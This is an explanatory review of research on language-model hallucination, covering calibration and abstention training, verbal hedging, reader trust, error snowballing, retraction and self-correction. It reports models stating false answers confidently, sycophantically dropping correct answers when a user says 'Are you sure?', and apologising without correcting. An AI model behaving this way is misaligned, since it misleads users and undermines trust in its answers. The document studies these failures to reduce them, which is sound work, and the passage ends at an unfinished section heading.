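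A calibration error of 21 points on unfamiliar tests is still large. For a version trained on mathematics, Damani and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples of reasoning about uncertainty. This gave the best calibration of all, but accuracy on other subjects dropped significantly, possibly because the fine-tuning erased some of what the model had learned earlier.

The method also doesn't teach a model to decline to answer. A random guess at a birthday has a positive expected reward, so the model maximizes its reward by giving a date and stating its confidence as 0.3%. Someone then has to decide how to use that number, and it doesn't help a user who ignores it.

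### Rewarding "I don't know"

Other methods reward declining directly. The usual scheme gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer, so a model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes two examples. TruthRL sets $\lambda$ to 1, which puts the threshold at 50%, and Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each value of $\lambda$. *TIAR* (2026) attributes a 19.1% cut in hallucination rates to three-level rewards.

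Training with a fixed penalty gives a model a single attitude to risk. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* therefore trains one model to follow any confidence target stated in the prompt, much as Kalai and colleagues propose for tests. It reports competitive calibration, with general abilities largely intact. This suggests that the four models did poorly at high targets because of how their developers trained them, and that training can improve their results.

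Training a model to decline questions it would get wrong also encourages it to decline some it would have got right. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for declining and found that it directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards cut wrong answers substantially without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

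Training can get stuck when a model keeps declining to answer. GRPO, a common algorithm, samples several responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the model declines every time, every response scores 0 and none is above average, so the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) describes this kind of collapse and ways to repair it.

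To avoid rewarding unnecessary refusals, *CalibraRL* (2026) uses the model's other attempts at the same question to estimate the probability that its accuracy on that question is below a threshold. The higher that probability, the larger the reward for declining. Suppose the threshold is 50% and every level of accuracy is equally likely beforehand. If one of eight attempts is right, the probability is 98%, and declining earns a high reward. If seven are right, the probability is 2%, and declining earns almost nothing. The model learns to decline on questions it usually gets wrong, and learns this more precisely than it could from a flat reward for "I don't know".

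### Objections

Users may prefer a guess to no answer. Someone trying to remember the title of a novel might be glad of a guess with a 30% chance of being right, because they can check it in seconds. A model that declined to answer whenever it was less than 75% confident would be less useful to them. Kalai and colleagues accept that the value of an answer depends on the context, and point out that a made-up expansion of an acronym is less harmful than a false capacity limit for an elevator. They also observe that OpenAI's own guidance treats giving no answer as better than giving a wrong one.

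Instead of bluffing or refusing, a model can give the part it knows, say that it is guessing, or ask a question. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that scoring responses only as right, wrong or declined leaves out these options. "Probably Stuart Woods, but check" is often better than a bare name or a refusal, but such scoring can't reward it properly.

Another objection is that any particular threshold is arbitrary, since nothing makes 75% the right target for a question about history, but a stated target doesn't have to be right to be useful. A test can use several targets, or even random ones, and measure whether the model adjusts. This reply works well for tests but less well for ordinary use, where people rarely state a confidence target. The model then has to infer the stakes, and tests that state their scoring rules don't measure whether it can. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests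 with unstated scoring are more realistic in this respect.

The strongest objection is that scoring can't give a model the ability to recognize which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Suppose the confidence target is 75%, so a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and declining scores 0. A model that is right 60% of the time and can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones loses an average of 0.6 points per question by answering. Its best policy is to decline every question, which eliminates its hallucinations but makes it useless. A second model with the same overall accuracy can sort the questions into two equal groups, on which it is right 90% and 30% of the time. It should answer only the first group, which earns it an average of 0.3 points across all the questions. Since both models have the same accuracy and face the same scoring, the gain comes entirely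 from the second model's ability to sort the questions.

Kalai and colleagues' best reply is that methods for improving and using the signal already exist, but accuracy scores discourage developers from adopting them. The check for consistent answers removed two-thirds of GPT-5's wrong answers, so the signal already contained usable information. Damani and colleagues achieved a higher AUROC, which suggests that the right incentives can also strengthen the signal. Neither result helps much with errors that a model makes consistently and with high certainty.

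### Have the benchmarks changed?

So far, change has come mainly from new tests rather than from new scoring for old ones. *AA-Omniscience* has deducted points for wrong answers since its launch in November 2025, and Anthropic now reports the resulting net score. But in May 2026, the *Nature* version still proposed open rubrics for the established benchmarks and described most popular ones as favouring guessing. The Open LLM Leaderboard, the source of several of the ten benchmarks, stopped updating in 2025.

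Developers still separate tests of hallucination from tests of capability. Anthropic's September 2026 card, for example, lists *AA-Omniscience* under "Honesty and hallucinations", and Humanity's Last Exam and three versions of SWE-bench under "Capabilities".

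## Why false answers sound as sure as true ones

A model could mark an uncertain answer with "I think" or "probably". Models seldom do this unless asked, so a guess usually reads just like a fact.

### Doubt in one or two words

Suppose a model writes "She was born on 15 June" about a little-known person and "He was born on 14 March" about Albert Einstein. The table gives invented probabilities for each word after the first, given the words before it.

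| | was | born | on | day | month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little-known person | 95% | 90% | 85% | 3.3% | 8.3% |
| Einstein | 95% | 90% | 85% | 99% | 99% |

The model gives the wording of both sentences equally high probability. Twelve of the year's 365 days fall on the 15th of a month, so a model with no information about the date gives "15" a probability of 12/365, and then gives "June" 1/12. The probability of "15 June" is therefore 1/365, or 0.27%. All the uncertainty is in those last two words, and the printed sentence doesn't show it.

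To warn the reader, the model would have to express doubt in its wording, for example by writing "probably" after "was". Many models carry an internal signal of doubt, but base models rarely hedge like this. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) attributes the lack of hedging to the authoritative text these models learn from.

Post-training may make a model less likely to hedge when it lacks knowledge, though it could also teach the model to hedge more. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) suggests that post-training makes explanations too convincing because the people who rate answers tend to prefer long, detailed ones. The paper does not test this hypothesis. The hypothesis fits evidence that post-training makes models more confident, though that evidence mostly concerns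 probabilities rather than tone.

### Whether hedges follow the model's doubt

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, compared how sure a model sounds with how consistently it answers. They split each response into $n$ assertions. For an assertion $A_i$, $\text{conf}(A_i)$ is the share of 20 further answers to the same question that don't contradict it. $\text{dec}(A_i)$, its decisiveness, is the probability that a reader would give it from the wording alone. The faithfulness of the response is

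$$1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\text{dec}(A_i) - \text{conf}(A_i)\right|$$

Their example is a response that states outright that Barack Obama is an American politician but hedges his birth year, 1961, with "I think" and "I'm not sure". Suppose all 20 further answers agree that he is a politician, but only 12 agree on the year. If the hedge makes the year sound 60% likely, the response scores a perfect 1. Without the hedge, the year sounds certain, the gap for that assertion is 0.4, and the score drops to 0.8. The score doesn't measure whether an answer is true, so a model that gives the same wrong year every time, without a hedge, also scores 1.

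The researchers tested five models from OpenAI and Google on two sets of factual questions. With an ordinary prompt, none of the models hedged, even when their answers varied a lot. When told to hedge uncertain answers, they sometimes did, but they also hedged consistent answers and left inconsistent ones unhedged. Gemini Ultra had the best score, 0.70.

That score is less impressive than it looks. The researchers give every level of confidence equal weight, so a model that always sounds certain scores 0.5. A model that sounds 50% sure of every answer would score 0.75, because numbers spread evenly from 0 to 1 are on average 0.25 away from 0.5. A model can therefore raise its score by hedging more, whether or not it hedges the right answers. The correlation between wording and consistency is better evidence, and that correlation was weak.

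*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets. Without special instructions, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, and they often sounded almost completely certain when their answers were very inconsistent. With the best of several simple instructions for each dataset, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62. The wording of the instruction made little difference. Longer prompts that told the model to reflect on its confidence before answering improved scores by up to 61%, and human judges preferred the results to those of a simple instruction 83% of the time.

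Methods designed to match a model's confidence to its accuracy didn't reliably make its wording more faithful. Liu and colleagues tried three such methods, and two of them lowered GPT-4o mini's score on one dataset from 0.57 to 0.13 and 0.21.

All these scores depend on how people understand phrases such as "perhaps". A model might use them in its own way, and a reader could learn its usage if it were regular enough. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each phrase, they calculated the model's average consistency in the sentences where it used that phrase and checked whether this average predicted its consistency elsewhere.

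The predictions were fairly accurate on new questions from the same dataset but less accurate on other datasets. For GPT-5, the average error rose from 11 to 26 percentage points. The phrases also had similar averages, so a reader would learn little from whether a model wrote "probably" or "possibly".

Most models ranked the phrases in a similar order across datasets, but largely because Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as a phrase. When they left it out, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Whether these models hedge at all seems to matter more than which hedge they use.

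### Teaching a model to hedge

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a way to train a model to hedge. The method samples many answers to each training question, measures how consistent they are, and converts the result into a phrase expressing uncertainty, using research on how people interpret such phrases. Another language model rewrites the answer to include the phrase, and the original model trains on the rewritten answers. This should change how firmly the model states facts but not which facts it states.

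The labels can go out of date, though. Yona, Geva and Matias point out that a fixed set of examples may teach a model to sound unsure about something it has since learned, or sure about something it has forgotten. A model might also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions an obscure name, without using its own uncertainty. That shortcut would produce many needless hedges on well-documented facts about obscure people.

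People also vary substantially in how much doubt they hear in the same hedge, according to *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025). Even a model that chose its words perfectly for the average reader would therefore mislead some readers. A percentage avoids this particular problem.

### Confidence as a percentage

Asking a model for its confidence as a percentage doesn't guarantee a useful number. A team at Carnegie Mellon University tested this in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (2025) by asking people and four chatbots to answer trivia questions, predict football results and Academy Award winners, and identify sketches in a game like Pictionary, and to state how confident they were.

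In the sketch game, 164 people each had 15 seconds to name each of 25 drawings by one artist. The first five were practice, with the correct answers given afterwards, and the main round of 20 had no feedback. Participants rated their confidence in every guess from 0% to 100%, and estimated their total score before and after the main round.

Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the university's account of the study, reports that Gemini predicted it would get 10.03 of the 20 sketches right. It got 0.93 right on average, and afterwards estimated that it had got 14.40 right. GPT-4 got 12.5 right, about as many as the people did.

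People were overconfident too, but they typically lowered their estimates after playing. Trent Cash, the lead author, gives the example of someone who predicts 18, scores 15 and then estimates that they scored 16. The chatbots tended, if anything, to become more confident. Nobody had told the people which guesses were wrong either, so they must have relied on something like a memory of having struggled. Gemini's estimate doesn't seem to have been based on anything similar.

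Gemini's result is an extreme case from an older model on a visual task, so it is poor evidence about current models' confidence in their answers to factual questions. The study covered two years and several versions of the chatbots. Anthropic's Sonnet was generally less overconfident than the others.

*Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie, 2024), a poster on earlier results, reports that ChatGPT's average confidence in its football predictions closely matched its accuracy. But neither the chatbots nor the people were very good at assigning higher confidence to the predictions that came true. On a scale where 0 means no relationship between confidence and accuracy and 1 means a perfect one, they all scored between 0.05 and 0.24.

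A model can also state high confidence so consistently that its confidence barely helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Performance of the Large Language Models*, GPT-4o correctly answered 166 of 237 questions from China's nursing licence exam. It stated high confidence, a score of 8 or more, for 165 of the 166 right answers and 67 of the 71 wrong ones. Its answers were right 70% of the time overall and 71% of the time when it stated high confidence.

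Low confidence was much more informative, since four of the five answers with a lower score were wrong. Five answers are too few to prove much, but they fit Cash's advice to ask a chatbot how sure it is about important questions, and to distrust the answer if it reports low confidence. Answers given with high confidence still need checking.

These results seem to conflict with the evidence that models can tell fairly well what they know. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) attributes part of the disagreement to how researchers measure confidence. Some ask a model to state its confidence, while others calculate it from probabilities or repeated answers. The calculated confidence can be informative even when the stated confidence is not.

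### How readers judge an answer

Steyvers and colleagues measured how much of this information reaches the reader. They recruited 301 people in the United States through an online platform and showed each of them 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right without seeing the model's own probability, which the researchers recorded separately. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o answered short trivia questions.

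The table gives the AUROC for the models' probabilities and for readers who saw the usual explanations.

| | Model | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic weren't reliably better at it.

Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy, but this finding is weaker because of how the researchers chose the questions. They chose them to cover all levels of model confidence, and the models got only 50–63% right. A reader who expected a chatbot's usual performance would have looked too trusting on these questions. The selection matters less for the AUROC, which depends only on whether readers trust right answers more than wrong ones.

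In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanation. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. Readers trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." The extra text didn't help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare sentence, a difference that could be due to chance.

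A friendly or conversational manner seems to have a similar effect. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes experiments by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more if it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Conversation weakened people's usual assumption that machines lack intuition and judgement. Giving users a way to verify the answers made them more sceptical.

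Danny Oppenheimer, one of the Carnegie Mellon researchers, points out that people learn from birth to judge how confident others are from signs such as a furrowed brow or a slow reply. A chatbot's text offers few such signs. Readers seem to rely instead on an answer's length, fluency and manner, which can be the same whether the answer is true or false.

### What a hedge gains and costs

Hedges change how much people trust an answer. In the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, readers trusted answers that began "I am not sure" least, those that began "I am somewhat sure" more, and those that began "I am sure" most. This held for all three models. The researchers had assigned the wording without regard to whether the answer was right, so it lowered trust in some true answers and raised trust in some false ones.

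A hedge therefore helps only if it appears more often on wrong answers. To estimate the benefit, the researchers kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's own confidence. In those ratings, readers estimated the models' accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

But participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. They chose the model's answer in 82% of cases across these experiments. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. The hedge gave them a reason to doubt an answer but didn't help them find a better one. Someone who can look the matter up or ask an expert should benefit more, although the experiments didn't test this.

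Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 75 right and 25 wrong, and hedges 20 of the wrong ones and 25 of the right ones. This separates right answers from wrong ones about as well as current methods can, with an AUROC of roughly 0.73.

| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 25 | 20 | 56% |
| Not hedged | 50 | 5 | 91% |

A reader who checks all 45 hedged answers catches 20 errors. Discarding those answers instead would avoid the same errors but lose a third of the true answers. If the model had hedged all 100 answers, the reader would be no better off than with no hedges.

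The reader's trust in chatbots matters as well as the wording of the answer. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to arrive at the right answer when the chatbot was wrong, and more likely to do so when it was right. Making people more suspicious of every chatbot answer would therefore prevent some errors but cause others.

Yona, Geva and Matias argue that a model loses more right answers by declining to answer than by hedging. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by declining, the model would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. Even at an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range they found in earlier studies, it would withhold about 28%. A model that hedges can still give those answers, much as a doctor can mention a possible diagnosis without claiming to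 be certain.

One proposal is to count only confident errors as hallucinations, so a wrong date given with an honest "I'm not sure" would not be one. This fits the usual requirement that a hallucination be presented as fact. But a model could then reduce its hallucination rate to zero by hedging everything, so a test that adopts this definition should also penalise needless hedges.

People may find constant hedging tiresome, and developers have some reason to fear that users will see it as incompetence. Yona and colleagues suggest hedging only the doubtful detail, such as one date in a biography or one line of code. This is also more useful than a general notice that the chatbot can make mistakes, because it shows the reader what to check.

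Hedging based on a model's own doubt won't catch an error the model makes consistently, such as always saying that Chuck Palahniuk wrote Stuart Woods's *Choke*. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and expect that only improving the model's knowledge will remove them.

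## What a model does after its first false statement

Once a language model has written a wrong answer, that answer becomes part of the text it continues. In its training text, explanations that follow an answer usually support it. The model is therefore most likely to justify the wrong answer, which usually requires more false statements.

### Snowballing

Zhang, Press and colleagues named this effect in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). They tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 questions, about whether a number is prime, whether any US senator from a given state had attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. Each question takes several steps to work out, but GPT-4 began 96% of its replies with "Yes" or "No", before writing out any steps. It got only 17% of the answers right, and ChatGPT got 40%. These scores understate the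 models' general ability, because all 500 questions in a set had the same right answer, and a model that leaned towards the other answer would get nearly all of them wrong.

GPT-4 said that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. When asked in a new conversation whether 13 divides 9677, it said no. GPT-4 recognised 87% of the false claims in its own explanations this way, and ChatGPT recognised 67%. For prime numbers, a tendency to say "no" could produce both the error and its later recognition. But in the other two sets of questions the wrong answer was "yes", so that tendency can't explain the results there.

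Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question made the models reason before answering. They then answered all the senator questions correctly and missed at most 10% of the prime questions and 30% of the flight questions. In about 95% of the cases where GPT-4 still failed, its reasoning contained a claim that it could recognise as false when asked about it separately.

A model may even misread the question to support an answer. In an example from *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers steered a small model towards saying that Ada could have won a golf tournament. In the question, Mel finished above Ada. The model wrote that this meant Ada finished above Mel, and concluded that Ada could have won.

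*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured snowballing in long factual answers from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. A claim was more likely to be false if the claim before it was false, by a factor that rose with model size from 1.08 to 1.71. Part of this could be due to the topic, since a model that knows little about someone's childhood will tend to get several claims about it wrong in a row. The effect remained in answers that mixed true and false claims, which rules out differences between whole answers as the explanation, but not differences between parts of the same answer.

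Despite the paper's title, the larger models were more accurate. After a true claim, the smallest model's next claim was false 74% of the time, compared with 29% for the model with 8 billion weights. Multiplying these rates by the two factors gives about 80% and 50% after a false claim, so a first error raised the larger model's error rate more.

The models' uncertainty about the next token rose sharply where a false claim began, then fell by half within one token. Semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, was about 30% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first in a run. These later claims were nearly four times as common as the first ones, so a detector that relies on uncertainty is most likely to miss the falsehoods that make up most of a long wrong answer.

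Chakrabarti also intervened while models were writing their answers. When a model's probabilities diverged too far from a stronger model's, the software reduced the probability of the tokens on which their disagreement was most unusual. This cut false claims in the rest of the answer by 35–74% across six models. The result is good evidence that later errors depend on what happens after the first one, but the method is a poor practical remedy because anyone who can run the stronger model could use it to answer instead.

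### Why models rarely take back an answer

A model could keep its first false statement from leading to more by admitting the mistake. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) studies retraction, which it defines as a model immediately acknowledging, without being prompted, that its answer is wrong, whether or not it then gives a correct one. The study tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Olmo 2 7B on two sets of questions. One set, based on Wikidata, asked for a person who met two conditions, such as a politician born in New York City. The other named a celebrity's less famous parent and asked for the celebrity.

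One wrong answer to the New York question was Hillary Clinton, who was born in Chicago. The researchers separately asked each model for the birthplace and profession of the person it had named. They kept a wrong answer only if the model's replies contradicted it, so that the model had the information needed to detect the mistake. They then put the answer at the start of the model's response to the original question and let the model continue.

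Llama retracted 26% of its wrong answers on the Wikidata questions and 15% on the celebrity questions. Olmo retracted 13% and 1.5%, and Qwen 11% and 3%. Between 77% and 99% of the answers the models retracted were wrong, depending on the model and question set.

To find out why retraction was so rare, Yang and Jia trained truth probes on 2,400 short answers from other datasets, half of them right and half wrong. They call a probe's estimate just after an answer the model's momentary belief. On the models' own answers, momentary belief predicted poorly whether an answer was right, but it predicted much better whether the model would retract it. Ordinary uncertainty predicted retraction much less well than momentary belief did.

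The models kept many wrong answers because their internal vectors just after answering resembled those for right answers. Llama could give Clinton's birthplace when asked, but this knowledge had too little effect on its internal state just after it had named her. This may also help explain why truth probes often fail on new data, since a probe that detects momentary belief will miss any falsehood the model represents as true at the time.

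The next experiment changed the belief directly. For each layer, the researchers calculated

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{right}} - \bar{h}_{\text{wrong}}$$

where the two terms are the average vectors after right and wrong answers in the probe's training data. Subtracting a multiple of $v$ at the last token of an answer made the models retract over 70% of all answers. Adding it cut retraction to nearly zero.

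The shift worked partly by changing whether the model kept writing. On the Wikidata questions, Llama normally stopped right after the name 74% of the time. Shifting its belief towards "right" raised this to 99%. With its belief shifted towards "wrong", it almost never stopped there and went on to mention things like the person's birthplace, which gave it something to check the answer against. Just adding the word "is" after the name, so that Llama had to continue, more than doubled retraction on the Wikidata questions, though not on the celebrity ones.

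The table shows how many answers Llama retracted out of 100 wrong ones and 100 right ones. These figures can be calculated from the published rates because the test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Wikidata: wrong | right | Celebrities: wrong | right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 26 | 3 | 15 | 4 |
| "Is" added | 57 | 12 | 14 | 3 |
| "Is" added, belief shifted towards "wrong" | 97 | 96 | 82 | 88 |
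| "Is" added, belief shifted towards "right" | 32 | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| Fine-tuned | 85 | 24 | 90 | 10 |

Shifting Llama's belief about its answer towards "wrong" made it retract right answers about as often as wrong ones. The belief clearly controls retraction, but shifting it in one direction doesn't help the model distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

Yang and Jia fine-tuned Llama to follow each name with "is the correct answer" or "is not the correct answer", as appropriate. It then retracted most of its wrong answers to new questions of the same kinds, but also more of its right ones. The original probe's estimates matched the truth more closely after training, and shifting the model's belief in an answer still controlled whether it retracted that answer. Training therefore seems to have made the belief more accurate rather than taught the model to ignore it.

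### Errors in the model's own text

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models treat an error differently when it is their own. When a user wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, one model explained that the answer is 2. When the same false answer stood at the start of the model's own response, the model simply ended its turn. Tsui planted errors of this kind, and harder ones in mathematical solutions, and defined a model's "blind spot" as

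$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after an error in its own text}}{\text{accuracy after the same error in the user's text}}$$

Across 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. At that rate, a model that recovered from 60 of 100 errors in a user's message would recover from only about 21 of the same errors in its own text. The comparison isn't perfect, because a model answers a user's error in a new turn but has to interrupt itself to fix its own.

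The effect was much smaller for mistakes that models had actually made. When Tsui presented these as the user's, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest. Zhang and colleagues found far higher recognition rates, but they asked about each claim in isolation, which is easier than finding an error in a whole solution.

Training data probably explains much of the blind spot. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in post-training examples. In collections of ordinary answers, the median example contained none, because people write and prefer answers without visible mistakes. In two large collections written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning examples cut its blind spot by 76%.

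Adding "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89% without any training. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer after 12% of the errors planted in its own text. Adding "Wait" raised this to 87%, compared with 84% with reasoning switched on. But every test item contained an error, so the experiment couldn't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

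### Reasoning models

Yang and Jia left out reasoning models because they often retract answers while reasoning but also explore unnecessary alternatives. Tsui found that reasoning models had little or no blind spot. They also avoid the original cause of snowballing, since they don't have to commit to an answer in the first word. Even so, they often fail to recover from an early mistake.

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, took correct solutions to competition mathematics problems and removed the sentences that gave away the final answer. They then changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared, and had models continue reasoning from the altered text. A 7-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 got 94.8% of the problems right with the unaltered text and 28.5% with the altered text. Qwen3-8B fell from 71.4% to 37.0%.

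This test is severe because the altered text is a nearly complete solution and looks convincing. On a separate benchmark of flawed first steps, the accuracy of eight reasoning models fell by at most 11.4%. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) also found that a small reasoning model's errors often began early and spread through steps that each seemed to follow from the last, though the model could sometimes recover from the same point.

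A model can recognise bad reasoning and still follow it. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave models passages of reasoning that answered a completely different question. The models usually recognised these passages as irrelevant, but tended to continue with them when the researchers inserted them into the models' own reasoning. Larger models were worse at recovering from short passages of this kind. When the inserted reasoning was about the right question but incorrect, adding "But wait, let me think again" helped considerably, though accuracy stayed well below what the models achieved when reasoning from scratch.

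The most direct evidence on factual errors comes from *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which used a stronger model to find the false step in a wrong solution and turn it into a separate question. In two Qwen3 models with 4 billion weights, one of them a reasoning model, nearly 70% of the hallucinations concerned facts that the model got right when asked separately. Earlier false statements didn't necessarily cause these hallucinations, because the preceding text can mislead a model without being false.

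Reasoning can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. On trivia questions, reasoning corrected some of Qwen3's wrong direct answers but overturned some right ones, according to *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026). *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) describes models that repeated one flawed thought in different words, or gave a final answer that contradicted their reasoning.

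*PHRBench* (2026) tested 18 models, including some larger commercial ones, by putting a false statement in the prompt. This lowered accuracy by an average of 7.7 percentage points compared with a true statement, and GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 61.6% to 44.7%. Correcting the falsehood and then reaching the right answer was relatively rare. Larger models often lost more points, but their accuracy was also higher to begin with. In the Qwen2.5 family, accuracy fell by about 15% of its starting value at every size.

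Snowballing therefore still occurs, though in a different form. Reasoning before answering removes the need to defend a hasty "Yes" or "No", but models can still build on a false step or a misleading passage. Most of the evidence comes from small open models, so the rates for today's strongest models could be much lower.

### "Are you sure?"

A user can question an answer instead of waiting for the model to retract it. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) tested ten models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. After a model answered a question with fixed options, a simulated user challenged the answer without giving evidence against it. On average, the models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 percentage points.

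The wording made a large difference. "Are you sure?" alone changed 27% of answers and lowered accuracy by 8 points. "I don't think so, are you sure?" changed 57% and lowered accuracy by 23 points.

All ten models changed a larger share of their wrong answers than of their right ones, so they had some useful signal of doubt. Accuracy still fell because most of them started with more right answers than wrong ones. GPT-4 began with 88% right, then changed about 10% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Per 100 answers, it lost about nine right ones and changed three or four wrong ones, not always to the right answer.

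A user who only expresses doubt seems to affect a model differently from one who proposes another answer. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, studied questions that open models with 7 to 9 billion weights answered correctly at first but got wrong after an objection. When the user named a wrong answer, some attention heads carried that opinion to the end of the prompt, where it biased the model's choice. When the user said only "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", largely different heads influenced the answer. Several of these encoded the original right answer, which suggests that they suppress it. If so, training a model not to adopt users' opinions might not stop it from abandoning its own answer when a user doubts it.

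### Stubbornness and overreaction

Models can also keep their first answers too readily. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then let it change its answer. The model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the second prompt hid its first answer, but 13.1% when the prompt showed it.

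Seeing the answer gave the model no new information about the city, yet it raised the model's confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points. A similar effect could contribute to snowballing, if a model treats what it has already written as evidence. But the model could still reject a wrong answer. When it was asked which of two numbers was even and was shown the wrong number as if that had been its first answer, it changed the answer 74.5% of the time. It changed its own correct answers only 8.8% of the time.

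The second prompt could also include advice from another model, along with that model's accuracy. (The adviser didn't exist.) Suppose Gemma is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser that is right 70% of the time picks the other option. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should become

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63$$

The model should therefore lose 17 points of confidence but keep its answer. On average, when Gemma couldn't see its first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.6 times as far as it should have, while supporting advice moved it only 1.1 times as far. In this example, the shift from opposing advice would leave the model only 37% confident, and it would switch its answer.

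Stubbornness and overreaction can therefore occur in the same model. Showing a model its own answer makes it too confident, and an objection then lowers its confidence too much. When given opposing advice, Gemma changed its answer 85% of the time if the answer was hidden and 39% if it was shown. GPT-4o showed both effects. The early reasoning model o1-preview also tended to keep its own answers when they were shown, but Kumaran and colleagues couldn't measure its reaction to advice in the same way because they had no access to its probabilities.

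### Four acts that look alike

When a model writes that it was wrong, it may be doing any of several things. The table illustrates these with invented replies about politicians born in New York City. Theodore Roosevelt was born there, but Hillary Clinton wasn't.

| Act | Example | First answer | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retracting a wrong answer | "Clinton wasn't born in New York City." | Wrong | None |
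| Correcting a wrong answer | "Clinton was born in Chicago, but Roosevelt was born in New York City." | Wrong | Right |
| Abandoning a right answer | "You're right, Roosevelt wasn't born in New York City." | Right | None |
| Apologising | "I'm sorry for the confusion. Clinton was born in New York City." | Wrong | Wrong |

Studies of self-correction measure different behaviors, so their rates aren't comparable. Yang and Jia count a retraction even if no right answer follows, while Tsui counts only cases that end in the right answer. Kumaran and colleagues use questions with two options, so a model that gives up a wrong answer automatically lands on the right one. A model can also give a right final answer without correcting anything, so *PHRBench* records separately whether the model accepts, avoids or corrects a false premise.

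A useful test of retraction has to count the right answers a model abandons as well as the wrong answers it retracts. Otherwise, it would favour a model that retracts everything, as Llama nearly did when researchers shifted its belief.

Apologies are a poor guide to whether a model has changed its answer. Laban and colleagues searched their conversations for words such as "sorry" and "apologize". Claude 2 changed 56% of its answers but apologised in only 14% of conversations. Cohere's Command XL apologised in 43% of conversations and changed only 15% of its answers, so in at least 28% it apologised and kept the same answer.

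## Whether models apologise or correct themselves more in some domains

Models give in to users more often on some subjects than on others, but the subject itself may not be the reason. There is less evidence about apologies, and a large recent study of them gives no figures by subject.

### Apologies after a challenge

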